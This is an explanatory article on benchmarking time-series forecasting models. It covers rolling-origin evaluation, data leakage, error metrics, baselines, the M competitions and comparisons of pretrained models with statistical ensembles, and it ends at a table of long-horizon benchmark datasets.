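# Evaluating time-series forecasting models: benchmarks and protocols for reliable comparison

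## How a forecasting comparison works

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a house's daily electricity use, an exchange rate at each close of trading, or the number of cars that pass a road sensor each hour. Time-series forecasting means predicting the next values of a series from its past values, sometimes with extra inputs such as the calendar or the weather. For decades, statisticians and econometricians did most of this work, but many machine-learning researchers have since joined them. Both groups rely on benchmarks to tell which models work. A forecasting benchmark is a collection of series with rules for testing models on it. The tester withholds the last part of each series, every model predicts the withheld values, and the model with the smallest errors ranks first.

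The rules leave the tester to decide how far ahead the models must predict, how much past data they may use, how to combine thousands of errors into one score, and which older methods to compare with the new one. Any of these decisions can change the ranking. They are easiest to understand by following one small comparison through all of them.

### One test on 38 houses

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compares 24 forecasting set-ups on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. Each home has one series of 1,861 daily readings, from 14 May 2020 to 17 June 2025.

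A model may use data only up to a moment called the forecast origin. It then predicts a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, which is 30 days in this study. The past values it takes as input are its lookback window. Neupane gave 120 days of history to the neural networks trained on the houses, and up to 512 days to three models that other groups had already trained on other data.

The information useful for a forecast changes with the horizon. The last few readings carry most of it one step ahead, but four hundred steps ahead they may be irrelevant, and the forecast depends mostly on trend and season, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*. This affects how models compare. In *ProbTS*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024) ran models from two research traditions on the same tasks and found that neural networks designed for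 long horizons tended to lose their lead on short ones.

Neupane then split the five years into three periods. The last 359 days, from 24 June 2024, are the test period, the 180 days before them are the validation period, and everything earlier is the training period, on which a model fits its parameters. The validation period is used to decide when to stop training and to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or model size, by comparing the errors they produce. Tuning on the test period instead would select settings that happened to suit those months, and the reported error would be too low.

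The simplest test, called fixed-origin evaluation, uses a single origin. For example, the models receive data up to 23 June 2024 and forecast the next 30 days, and the error is computed over those days. In Erbil, this would have tested the models only on early summer, although these homes use 22 percent less than their average in July and 27 percent more in January. Svetunkov (2025) also warns in *Rolling Origin* that, with a single window, one outlier or sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a more appropriate one.

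Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many successive origins. Neupane used 48 origins, seven days apart. From each origin, every set-up forecast 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per set-up. Before scoring, the code checked that all 24 set-ups had forecast exactly the same combinations of house, origin and day.

The figure of 54,720 makes the test look a little larger than it is. The forecast origins are a week apart and the horizon is 30 days, so the windows overlap. Most test days receive four or five forecasts, and the forecasts cover only 13,642 actual readings. Neupane's significance tests sensibly treat each house, not each forecast, as one observation. Every origin also falls on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead results cover only Mondays. This probably does little harm here because the weekly rhythm in these homes is weak, but it would matter in a shop or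 an office.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the further settings that a rolling design requires: the length of the test set, the horizon, the step between origins, and whether the training window expands to keep all past data or stays the same length by dropping the oldest data as it moves. LinkedIn's engineers recommend in *Greykite* (2022) that each test window be as long as the horizon people need in practice.

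The tester must also decide whether to refit the models as new data arrive. Neupane refitted the statistical models every 28 days but trained the neural networks only once, before the test period. By the last forecast origin, the networks' parameters were eleven months old, although the networks still received recent values as input. This is realistic because neural networks take a lot of computation to retrain, but it means the test compares refitting schedules as well as models.

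### Keeping the future out of training

Randomly splitting a time series into training and test sets can make a forecasting model look far more accurate than it is. Random splits are standard in most of machine learning, and they are fair when the examples are unrelated, as in a collection of photographs. In a time series, a random split can put a house's electricity readings for 10 and 12 March into training and ask the model for 11 March. Consumption drifts slowly, so having the readings on both sides makes the missing one much easier to estimate, but a real forecaster wouldn't have the reading for 12 March. The test therefore measures how well the model fills gaps, not how well it forecasts.

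Hewamalage and colleagues list other objections to shuffling. It leaves gaps in the training series, which make it harder for a model to learn how each value depends on the one before, and some models cannot handle gaps at all. A random split can also put every Sunday in the test set, so the model has no Sundays to learn from.

Hewamalage and colleagues accept random splits in some cases. A purely autoregressive model computes each forecast from a fixed number of past values and carries no memory from one window to the next. If such a model has captured all the regularity in a series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, its errors contain no remaining pattern. Filling a gap is then no easier than forecasting, so a random split gives a valid estimate. They base this on theoretical and experimental work by Bergmeir and others from 2018. They recommend random splits, with a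 check on the model's errors for leftover patterns, when series are so short that the first origins of a rolling test would have almost no training data. For longer series, they recommend rolling origins.

Even when the data are split in the right order, information about the test data can reach the model before the test. This is called leakage, and it often happens during data preparation. To show the size of the effect, Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. No method can truly beat repeating the last value on such a series. They broke the series into slow and fast components, forecast each component with its own model, and tested from 50 origins with a horizon of 20 steps. When they decomposed the whole series before splitting it, the root mean squared error was 3.12, against 3.46 for repeating the last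 value. The forecasts appeared better because the slow components contained information about future values. When they redid the decomposition at each origin using only past data, the error rose to 5.65.

Extra inputs raise the same problem. Some of Neupane's set-ups received the recorded weather for the days they had to forecast, which no real forecaster has. Neupane disclosed this and intended it as an upper limit on how much weather information could help. The weather data improved none of the models that Neupane ran both with and without it. The weather record also looks faulty, because exact temperature values recur across years on 68 percent of dates, as if someone had filled gaps with copies of one year.

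### Measuring the error

Write $y_t$ for the actual value at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The two most common measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) reward different forecasts. Suppose a shop sells a slow-moving product, and tomorrow's sales have five equally likely outcomes: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. A model that forecasts 0 is exactly right four times in five and wrong by 10 once, so its expected MAE is 10/5 = 2 and its expected MSE is 100/5 = 20. A model that forecasts 2 is wrong by 2 four times and by 8 once, so its expected MAE is 16/5 = 3.2 and its expected MSE is (16 + 64)/5 = 16. The forecast of 0 is therefore better by MAE, and the forecast of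 2 is better by MSE.

MAE is lowest when the forecast is the median of the outcomes, and MSE is lowest when it is the mean. Raising a forecast by a tiny step reduces its absolute error by that step for every outcome above it and increases it by the same step for every outcome below it. The total is therefore smallest when as many outcomes lie above the forecast as below it, which is at the median, here 0. Squaring the errors gives distant outcomes more influence than near ones, and the total is smallest where the signed errors $y-\hat{y}$ sum to zero, which is at the mean, here 2. When outcomes spread evenly around their centre, the median and mean coincide and the choice of metric matters little, but sales, electricity use and many other quantities have a long upper tail.

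Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, extends the idea to any point of the distribution. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the value below which the outcome falls with probability $\alpha$; the median is the quantile at 0.5. For a forecast $\hat{q}$ of that quantile the loss is

$$\rho_\alpha(y,\hat{q})=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-\hat{q}) & \text{if } y\ge \hat{q},\\ (1-\alpha)\,(\hat{q}-y) & \text{if } y<\hat{q}.\end{cases}$$

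At $\alpha=0.9$, a forecast that is one unit too low costs 0.9 and one that is a unit too high costs 0.1, so the best forecast lies high enough that the outcome exceeds it only one time in ten. At $\alpha=0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error. A shopkeeper who dreads empty shelves cares about the 0.9 quantile, and by that measure neither earlier forecast for the slow-moving product is much good:

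| Forecast | MAE | MSE | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2** | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | **16** | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | **0.8** |

Some models forecast the whole distribution of outcomes. The usual score for them is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the quantile loss over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha\big(y,\hat{q}^{(\alpha)}\big)\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{2}{9}\sum_{\alpha=0.1,\,0.2,\dots,\,0.9}\rho_\alpha\big(y,\hat{q}^{(\alpha)}\big).$$

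Neupane used the sum on the right, which takes nine quantiles per forecast and leaves out the outermost tails. CRPS rewards forecasts that state their uncertainty accurately. If a model puts all its probability on a single value, its CRPS equals the absolute error, so CRPS extends MAE from single values to distributions.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that forecasters need to know the measure, or the target it stands for, before they start, because each measure has its own ideal forecast. For example, Neupane trained the tree-based models on squared error in an early run and then used their output as a median, and 57 percent of outcomes fell below it. When the models were retrained on absolute error, the share was 51 percent.

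The same mismatch between training loss and final score can bias a comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues report papers that score by MAE but train their own method on absolute error and every rival on squared error. They also warn that on series made mostly of zeros, MAE can favor a model that always predicts zero, which is useless for ordering stock. However, they cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others in which, given many series, different measures agreed on the best methods and a mismatch between training loss and final score hardly mattered. That result can't be relied on when a comparison uses only a few skewed series.

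MAE and MSE depend on the scale of the data, which makes them awkward across series. The median daily use in Erbil ranges from about 7 kWh in one house to about 36 in another, and a plain average of errors would mostly reflect the big consumers. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error as the standard remedy:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE of the forecasts}}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

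Here $T$ is the length of the data before the test period and $m$ is the length of the season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. The denominator is the average absolute error, on the data before the test period, of forecasting each value as the value one season earlier. With $m=1$, this forecast repeats the previous value. Like MAE, MASE is lowest in expectation when the forecast is the median.

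A MASE below 1 doesn't always mean that a model beat the simple rule on the test period, though people often read it that way. In Neupane's results for the first week ahead, the simple rule itself has a MASE of 0.861, because the test year was calmer than the years that set the scale. A good forecast can also score well above 1. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a denominator computed one step ahead comes from an easier forecasting problem, so it is small compared with the errors to expect many steps ahead. Running the simple rule on the test period as well and comparing errors there fixes both problems. Neupane does this by dividing each model's MASE by that of the simple rule for the same house. Averaging such ratios over many different datasets is harder.

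### Baselines and kinds of model

A baseline is an existing method that a new one is meant to beat. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every step of the horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point of the last season. With a weekly season and a Sunday origin, for example, the forecasts for the next two Tuesdays are both last Tuesday's reading. On the Erbil homes, the two methods are almost equally accurate over a week, with MAEs of 7.04 and 7.05 kWh, because the weekly pattern is faint.

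These rules take almost no computation, and leaving them out can hide a model's failure. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, so the naive forecast is hard to beat on them. The Autoformer paper tested its neural forecasting model on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead without a naive forecast for comparison. When Hewamalage and colleagues added one, its MSE was 0.078 at 96 days and 0.817 at 720 days, compared with the 0.197 and 1.447 reported for Autoformer. The baseline must also suit the data. Informer, another neural model, had beaten a statistical model with no seasonal component on hourly data with strong daily cycles. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave the statistical model daily and yearly cycles, its MSE on one such dataset was 0.140, compared with 0.257 for the better of two Informer versions.

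The statistical model in that test belongs to the ARIMA family, which predicts a series from its recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after replacing each value with its change from the previous one. Exponential smoothing, the other classical family, keeps running estimates of the level, trend and season of a series and adjusts them with each new observation. Linear models such as DLinear predict each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window, with weights learned in training. Transformers are neural networks that use attention, an operation that computes from the input how much weight to give each part of it. PatchTST applies attention across short segments of a series, and iTransformer applies it across several series. Forecasters also use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left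 by those before it.

Many datasets record several series at the same times, and each series is called a channel. A common benchmark of hourly electricity use has 321 channels, one per customer. A model can take all channels as input, or it can forecast each channel from only that channel's past. The second kind of model is called channel-independent.

Models also differ in whether they share parameters across series. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference using a function $\mathcal{F}$ that forecasts series $i$ from its past. A global model uses one set of parameters $\theta$ for all series, a local model uses a separate set $\theta^i$ for each, and a hybrid model combines shared parameters $\theta$ with series-specific parameters $\phi^i$. PatchTST is channel-independent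 because it reads one customer at a time, and global because it uses the same parameters for every customer. ARIMA and exponential smoothing are normally local. A global model learns from all the data at once and can forecast a series that was absent from its training, whereas a local model would need a new fit.

Developers of pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, take the global approach furthest by training one large network on many series from many fields and releasing it for use on new ones. A forecast that such a model makes without training on the target series is called zero-shot. Neupane made zero-shot forecasts with two Chronos models and TimesFM-2.5. Zero-shot results mean little if the test series were in the pretraining data, but the series from household meters in Iraq almost certainly were not.

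### Which model to use, and which idea is better

Neupane found that model rankings changed with the forecast horizon. One day ahead, Chronos-2 cut the scaled error of the seasonal naive forecast by 25.4 percent and was significantly better than all 23 alternatives by CRPS. Over one week, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and an average of seven different models tied, each cutting the error by 22 percent. Over 30 days, two averages of different models did best. Rankings also depended on the measure. In the one-week results, XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, had a lower MAE than any neural network trained on the houses, but it ranked only 15th of 24 by CRPS because its 80 percent prediction intervals contained only 74 percent of outcomes. On both measures, exponential smoothing beat all the networks trained from scratch.

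For someone who has to forecast household demand in Erbil, this comparison is close to ideal evidence. Armstrong (2001) argues in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that methods should be tested in the situations where people will use them, and here the data, horizon and forecast schedule resemble those of the real task. The comparison shows which model to use on given data. It can compare whole packages, quirks included, because a user would adopt the whole package.

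Researchers usually want to know which design idea is better in general, such as whether attention beats a weighted sum or pretraining beats training from scratch. Moretti and colleagues argue that a ranking of complete models cannot settle this, because the models differ in many ways at once and nobody can tell which difference produced the gain. Neupane's test has the same limit. Chronos-2 beat PatchTST, but it also read up to 512 days of history where PatchTST read 120, and the two networks differ in architecture and training data. To credit the gain to pretraining, an experimenter would have to give one network the same history both times, change only the pretraining, and repeat the test on series very unlike electricity meter readings.

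## Forecasting competitions and the strength of simple statistical methods

Neupane ran all 24 set-ups in the Erbil test, so, as in most published comparisons, someone more familiar with one of the losing methods might have got better results from it. Forecasting competitions remove much of this doubt. The organisers publish the history of many series but keep the last part of each one secret, so nobody can tune on the test period. Entrants, who usually know their own method well and want it to win, submit forecasts before a deadline. The organisers then score every entry against the withheld values with the same formula.

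The best-known contests are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, published in 1982, had 1,001 series and seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew personally. The third, published in 2000, had 3,003 series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) recall in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the early competitions led researchers to believe that simple methods and combinations of them were as accurate as sophisticated ones. M4 tested that belief on a much larger scale.

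### M4: 100,000 series and 61 methods

According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, M4 opened on 1 January 2018 and closed on 31 May, and the organisers released the test data on 4 July. The series came from business, finance, industry, demography and economics. Entrants saw only the numbers, not the variable names, and had to forecast each series from a single origin at its end.

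| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 |

M4 had some protection against the risks of a single origin, since it had so many series and they ended at different dates.

The organisers ranked point forecasts by a combined measure called the overall weighted average, or OWA. One half of it is MASE. The other half is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

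$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $T$ the forecast origin. Despite its name, sMAPE treats high and low forecasts differently. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent and a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent. To combine the two measures, the organisers averaged each over all series and divided it by the score of a reference method called Naïve 2, which removes any seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back:

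$$\text{OWA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naïve 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naïve 2}}}\right).$$

A method that cuts the sMAPE of Naïve 2 by 10 percent and its MASE by 6 percent therefore has an OWA of 0.92.

The M4 competition attracted 248 individuals and teams, but only 50 of them submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods, including the organisers' own benchmarks.

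Combinations did best as a group. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 averaged the forecasts of several methods, most of them statistical. The organisers' main benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing. None of the six pure machine-learning methods submitted beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve 2.

Averaging helps for a simple reason. Suppose four methods forecast the same value with errors $e_1,\dots,e_4$. The error of the averaged forecast is the average of the errors, and

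$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}e_i\right)^2\le\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}e_i^2 .$$

The squared error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the four methods, and the same holds for absolute error. The gain depends on how much the methods disagree. If the four errors have mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the averaged error has variance $\sigma^2(1+3\rho)/4$. With $\rho=0.8$, this is $0.85\,\sigma^2$, so averaging cuts the expected squared error by 15 percent even when the methods' errors are highly correlated. One of the four methods may beat the averaged forecast on a given series, but the forecaster rarely knows in advance which one.

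The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber. By sMAPE, it was almost 10 percent more accurate than Comb. Smyl (2020) combined exponential smoothing with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. The smoothing equations estimate the level and seasonality of each series, using parameters specific to that series. The program divides these out, forecasts what remains with the LSTM, whose parameters are shared across many series, and then multiplies the level and seasonality back in. The second-placed entry, from the universities of A Coruña and Monash, averaged the forecasts of standard methods, mostly statistical ones, using weights that a machine-learning model chose for each series.

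Before the competition, the organisers predicted that simple methods would come close to the most accurate ones, and they considered this refuted by Smyl's margin. Still, the two leading methods relied heavily on statistical components, and Makridakis and colleagues later described them as about as accurate as a much simpler entry by Petropoulos and Svetunkov. That entry fitted four statistical methods to each series and took the median of their forecasts. It needed no training across series and has since become a standard benchmark for neural models. Pure machine learning methods performed poorly, but there were only six such entries, and the next competition reversed this result.

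### What M5 and M6 changed

M5 took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a data-science contest website, and drew 5,507 teams. Its data were the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten American Walmart stores. Adding up these sales by store, state, department and category gave 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation. Entrants forecast 28 days ahead and, unlike in M4, also received prices, holidays and the days on which stores accepted food benefits. Many products sell nothing on most days, so the organisers scored forecasts by squared error to avoid rewarding forecasts of zero.

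Machine learning clearly won. The most accurate of the organisers' 24 benchmarks fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and summed the forecasts to predict higher-level totals. Makridakis and colleagues found that only 415 teams, or 7.5 percent, beat it. The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, had an error 22.4 percent lower than this benchmark's. Averaging worked for machine learning too, as the winning solution trained 220 gradient-boosted tree models, each on many products at once, and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each series.

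The scoring rule made this gain look broader than it was. Each of the 12 levels carried the same weight, so the single series of total sales counted for as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by 40 percent on average for total sales, but by only about 3 percent at the three most detailed levels, which shops use to decide what to reorder. Some of the gain also came from the extra inputs. Adding information about promotions and events to one of the organisers' exponential smoothing benchmarks reduced its error by 5.7 percent.

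M5 also shows how unreliable a single test window can be. All the series ended on the same day, so anything unusual in the four-week test window affected all of them. If each team had chosen its best submission, 672 teams would have beaten the top benchmark, but many picked a worse one because their validation scores were misleading. Nearly all of the top 50 teams had validated on at least the last four 28-day windows, which is a small rolling-origin evaluation.

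M6 moved to finance and ran live for a year from early 2022. Every four weeks, entrants estimated the probability that each of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds would land in each fifth of a ranking by return over the next four weeks. Because entrants submitted their forecasts before the returns occurred, the organisers did not have to hide any test data. Most teams did worse than a forecast that gave every fifth a probability of 20 percent, and forecast accuracy had little connection with investment returns. The simplest rule is very hard to beat on asset returns, as it is on the exchange rates in the previous section.

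### Whether the series resemble real forecasting work

The results of M4 are a guide to practice only if its series resemble the ones that people have to forecast, and some practitioners doubted that they do. Darin and Stellwagen, who work for ForecastPro, the company that won M4's weekly category, wrote that many of the weekly series differed from those they see in business. Michael Brundage of Google, in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), praised the contest but also described how it differed from practical forecasting. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, summarise the complaints that M4 had too few weekly, daily and hourly series and left out the prices, promotions and links between products and stores that a business forecaster would normally use.

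The design of M4 supports the critics on these points. Only 5,000 of its 100,000 series are weekly or more frequent, and none has the long runs of zeros that are common in retail. Brundage and a co-author, Chris Fry, also argued from experience that machine-learning methods that learn across series are significantly better than statistical ones on business data of this kind. If so, M4's choice of data favoured simple methods.

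*Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* (Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues, 2020) describes each series by features such as its predictability and the strength of its trend and seasonality. It then places every series on a two-dimensional map, where similar series lie close together, and compares the areas that different competitions cover. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, Spiliotis and colleagues concluded that M4 was more diverse than the earlier competitions but, like the critics, noted the lack of series with many zeros and a possible shortage of high-frequency ones. Makridakis, one of the competition organisers, co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check.

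Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six earlier Kaggle competitions with daily or weekly data, four from retail, one on restaurant visits and one on Wikipedia page traffic. By their measure, these series were harder to predict than those of M3 and M4, and most contained many zeros. As in M4, combinations of models trained across series tended to win. However, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks did well without the statistical components that the M4 winners had used. Bojer and Meldgaard published these findings as a forecast of the M5 results, which largely matched it.

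M5 provided the requested business data, and its series seem typical of grocery retail. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared them with sales data from the retailer Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain and found only small differences. Makridakis and colleagues, who organized M5, warn against applying its findings beyond retail sales.

Simple statistical methods, and especially averages of them, perform very well on short monthly, quarterly and yearly series that are largely unrelated and have no extra inputs. They do less well against models that can learn from thousands of related series and use price and calendar data. A paper that introduces a general-purpose model has to show that it beats simple methods on both kinds of data.

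### Pretrained models against a statistical ensemble

Developers of pretrained models say that theirs do this. Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) doubted it and ran a controlled test, described in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*. Cross-frequency transfer learning means training one network on series of different frequencies, such as daily, monthly and yearly, and applying it to new series. All the researchers worked at Amazon, and two of them, Michael Mahoney and Andrew Gordon Wilson, also co-authored Chronos, one of the best-known pretrained models.

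The team reimplemented four neural networks: PatchTST, Chronos-Bolt, N-BEATS (a deep stack of fully connected layers) and MQCNN (a convolutional network that forecasts quantiles). All four used the same pretraining data, loss function and evaluation code. The team tuned only the learning rate and the number of training steps, and mostly used default settings for the rest.

They tested the networks on 15 datasets, which they made by splitting data from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions and an earlier tourism competition by frequency. The datasets hold about 105,000 series in total. Such data have been public for years, so a pretrained model may have trained on them. To avoid this, the team pretrained only on private retail demand data, with more than a billion series, and on artificially generated trends, waves and random curves. They used the competition data only for the final test and kept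 the competitions' original horizons.

The statistical side had two methods. One was ARIMA with automatic selection of its settings for each series. The other was a version of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's ensemble, which fits ARIMA, exponential smoothing, complex exponential smoothing and the Theta method to each series. Theta splits a series into lines with exaggerated and flattened curvature, extends them separately and averages the results. Each of the four gives a normal distribution with mean $\hat{\mu}_i$ and variance $\hat{\sigma}_i^2$, and the ensemble averages both:

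$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\hat{\mu}_i,\qquad \hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\hat{\sigma}_i^2 .$$

Olivares and colleagues report that the statistical methods had the lowest errors on 11 of the 15 datasets. In averages weighted by dataset size, the best pretrained models trailed them by 8.2 percent on scaled CRPS (total CRPS divided by the sum of the absolute actual values) and by 20 percent on MASE. Unlike the usual MASE, theirs divides a model's error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same test steps, so a score of 1 means the two errors are equal.

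The detailed scores do not support margins this large. Monthly, quarterly and yearly M4 series make up about nine tenths of the test data, so they dominate any average weighted by size. On all three groups, PatchTST has a lower MASE than the ensemble. The column of the results that should give the best reimplemented network leaves PatchTST out there and gives the best of the other three:

| M4 series | Statistical ensemble | Network listed as best | PatchTST |
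|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly (48,000) | 0.811 | 0.864 | **0.800** |
| Quarterly (24,000) | 0.838 | 0.936 | **0.795** |
| Yearly (23,000) | 0.814 | 0.944 | **0.700** |

Averaged over these 95,000 series, PatchTST's error is about 5 percent lower than the ensemble's. The CRPS results have a similar fault. On the yearly series, the ensemble scores 0.115 and the best competing score is listed as 0.133, but PatchTST scored 0.121. On the monthly series, PatchTST is slightly ahead, at 0.095 against the ensemble's 0.096. The paper's appendix also states that no neural network ever had the lowest MASE, which its own scores contradict.

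With these corrections, simple methods still perform well in the study. On the three large M4 groups, N-BEATS, MQCNN and Chronos-Bolt all had a higher MASE than the ensemble, despite their very large pretraining data. On monthly tourism data, the ensemble's MASE was 0.333, compared with 0.509 for the best of the four networks. Overall, the ensemble and the best network are close, and which one leads depends on the measure and the dataset.

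The result also applies to networks trained mostly on retail sales, an unusual choice of data for forecasting economic and demographic series. More varied training data might have helped. Adding the artificial series to the pretraining data cut the scaled CRPS of N-BEATS by 7 percent, from 0.116 to 0.108.

Olivares and colleagues also tested some released models, but grouped them separately because they could not rule out that these had been trained on the test data. TimesFM, a pretrained model from Google, had been trained on M4. Its scaled CRPS was 31 percent lower than the ensemble's on M4's monthly series and 6 percent lower on M3's. Partial memorisation of M4 could explain this difference, but so may differences between the two collections. Olivares and colleagues left TimesFM out of their headline margins.

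### The complaint about weak baselines

Christoph Bergmeir, who co-wrote the guide by Hewamalage and colleagues, had made this complaint more generally a year earlier in *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024). Bergmeir checked results reported in papers on pretrained models and found that the models often performed far worse than claimed. The statistical baselines were often badly implemented, selected to suit the new model, or missing. In a talk at a machine-learning conference the same year, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir added that more training data does not always help and that poor evaluation can hide this.

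Rob Hyndman, a statistician who wrote widely used forecasting software, repeated the complaint on 25 August 2026 in answer to a journalist's questions. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) calls weak baselines the biggest problem that Bergmeir identified, and writes that papers compare their models with "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods". De-ensembled means that ARIMA and exponential smoothing are tested separately and their average is left out, although competitions have shown for decades that the average performs better. Hyndman advises organisations to ask how a paper's authors tuned the statistical methods, and to run a rolling-origin test on their own data, partly because most public test datasets are already in the training data of pretrained models. The computation a model needs should count as well, since an average of ARIMA,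 exponential smoothing and Theta needs little and is easy to explain.

Hyndman's statement adds authority to the complaint but no new measurements. The same is true of *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that every deep-learning paper on forecasting include classical baselines suited to the type of series. Olivares and colleagues offer more concrete support from the published results of Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce. Its developers reported average gains of 35 to 38 percent over exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. On individual datasets, however, Moirai was 94 percent better than exponential smoothing on M4's hourly series and 77 percent worse on quarterly tourism data. Exponential smoothing is a stable method, so swings of this size suggest that something went wrong when the developers ran exponential smoothing.

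The developers of Chronos reported gains of 35 to 47 percent over the same three statistical methods, averaged over 27 datasets. Olivares and colleagues object that every dataset counted equally, so a few with only a handful of series had as much influence on the result as M4's 48,000 monthly ones. This objection is weaker than the one about Moirai. Equal weights are reasonable for measuring how a model does across many kinds of data, and weighting by size would make the average depend mostly on M4.

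### Tests on data that no model had seen

*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* illustrates why the baseline matters. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models on one home's daily electricity use in 2023 and 2024. They had not published the series before, so no model could have trained on it. They ran TimesFM, TimeGPT and TiReX zero-shot, then fine-tuned TimesFM on the home's data and compared it with SAMFormer, a small attention-based network trained from scratch. With 128 days of input and a 128-day horizon, SAMFormer had an MAE of 4.28, averaged over five runs, and the fine-tuned TimesFM had an MAE of 4.49. TimesFM has about 500 million parameters, and SAMFormer has fewer than 50,000.

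The paper concludes that a small dedicated model can beat a large pretrained one, but its own zero-shot results weaken this claim. With the same input length and horizon, TiReX had an MAE of 3.78 without any training on the home. If the two experiments used the same test days, which the paper does not make clear, the pretrained TiReX was the most accurate model in the study, by about 12 percent.

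The study covers one home over two years. Each window of 128 days of input and 128 days of forecast takes up more than a third of the data, so the test can contain very few independent windows. The study included no statistical methods, not even a seasonal naive forecast, so it is unclear whether an MAE of 4.28 is excellent for this home or worse than repeating the previous week's values. The results show that TimesFM's size was not clearly justified here, but they provide no basis for deciding whether to use a neural network at all.

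Neupane's test in Erbil includes the baselines that this one lacks, and it is better evidence for pretrained models than the percentages their developers report. Chronos-2, which is newer than any of the models that Olivares and colleagues tested, was the most accurate there one day ahead, but averages of different models' forecasts matched it over a week and beat it over 30 days. This suggests that a new pretrained model can beat a well-run single method at short range, but that a combination is still hard to beat at longer range. The test covers only household electricity in one city. Live tests, which score forecasts made before the outcome exists, can extend the comparison to other kinds of series without the risk that a model was trained on the outcomes.

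## The long-horizon benchmark: a linear model, Transformers and the length of the input

Most researchers who design neural forecasting networks test them on a small set of public datasets that became popular after the 2021 paper on Informer, an early Transformer for long-horizon forecasting. They rarely use competition data or newly collected series. This benchmark has no organiser and no secret test period. Each team runs its own model, either runs the competing models or copies their scores from earlier papers, and reports the results in one table.

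### Eight datasets and one score

| Dataset | Channels | Interval | Time steps | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | The same measurements, taken more often |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | Consumption of 321 customers |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways |
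| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | Weather readings from Germany in 2020 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | Exchange rates of eight countries |

ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature, where "transformer" means the electrical equipment, not the neural network.

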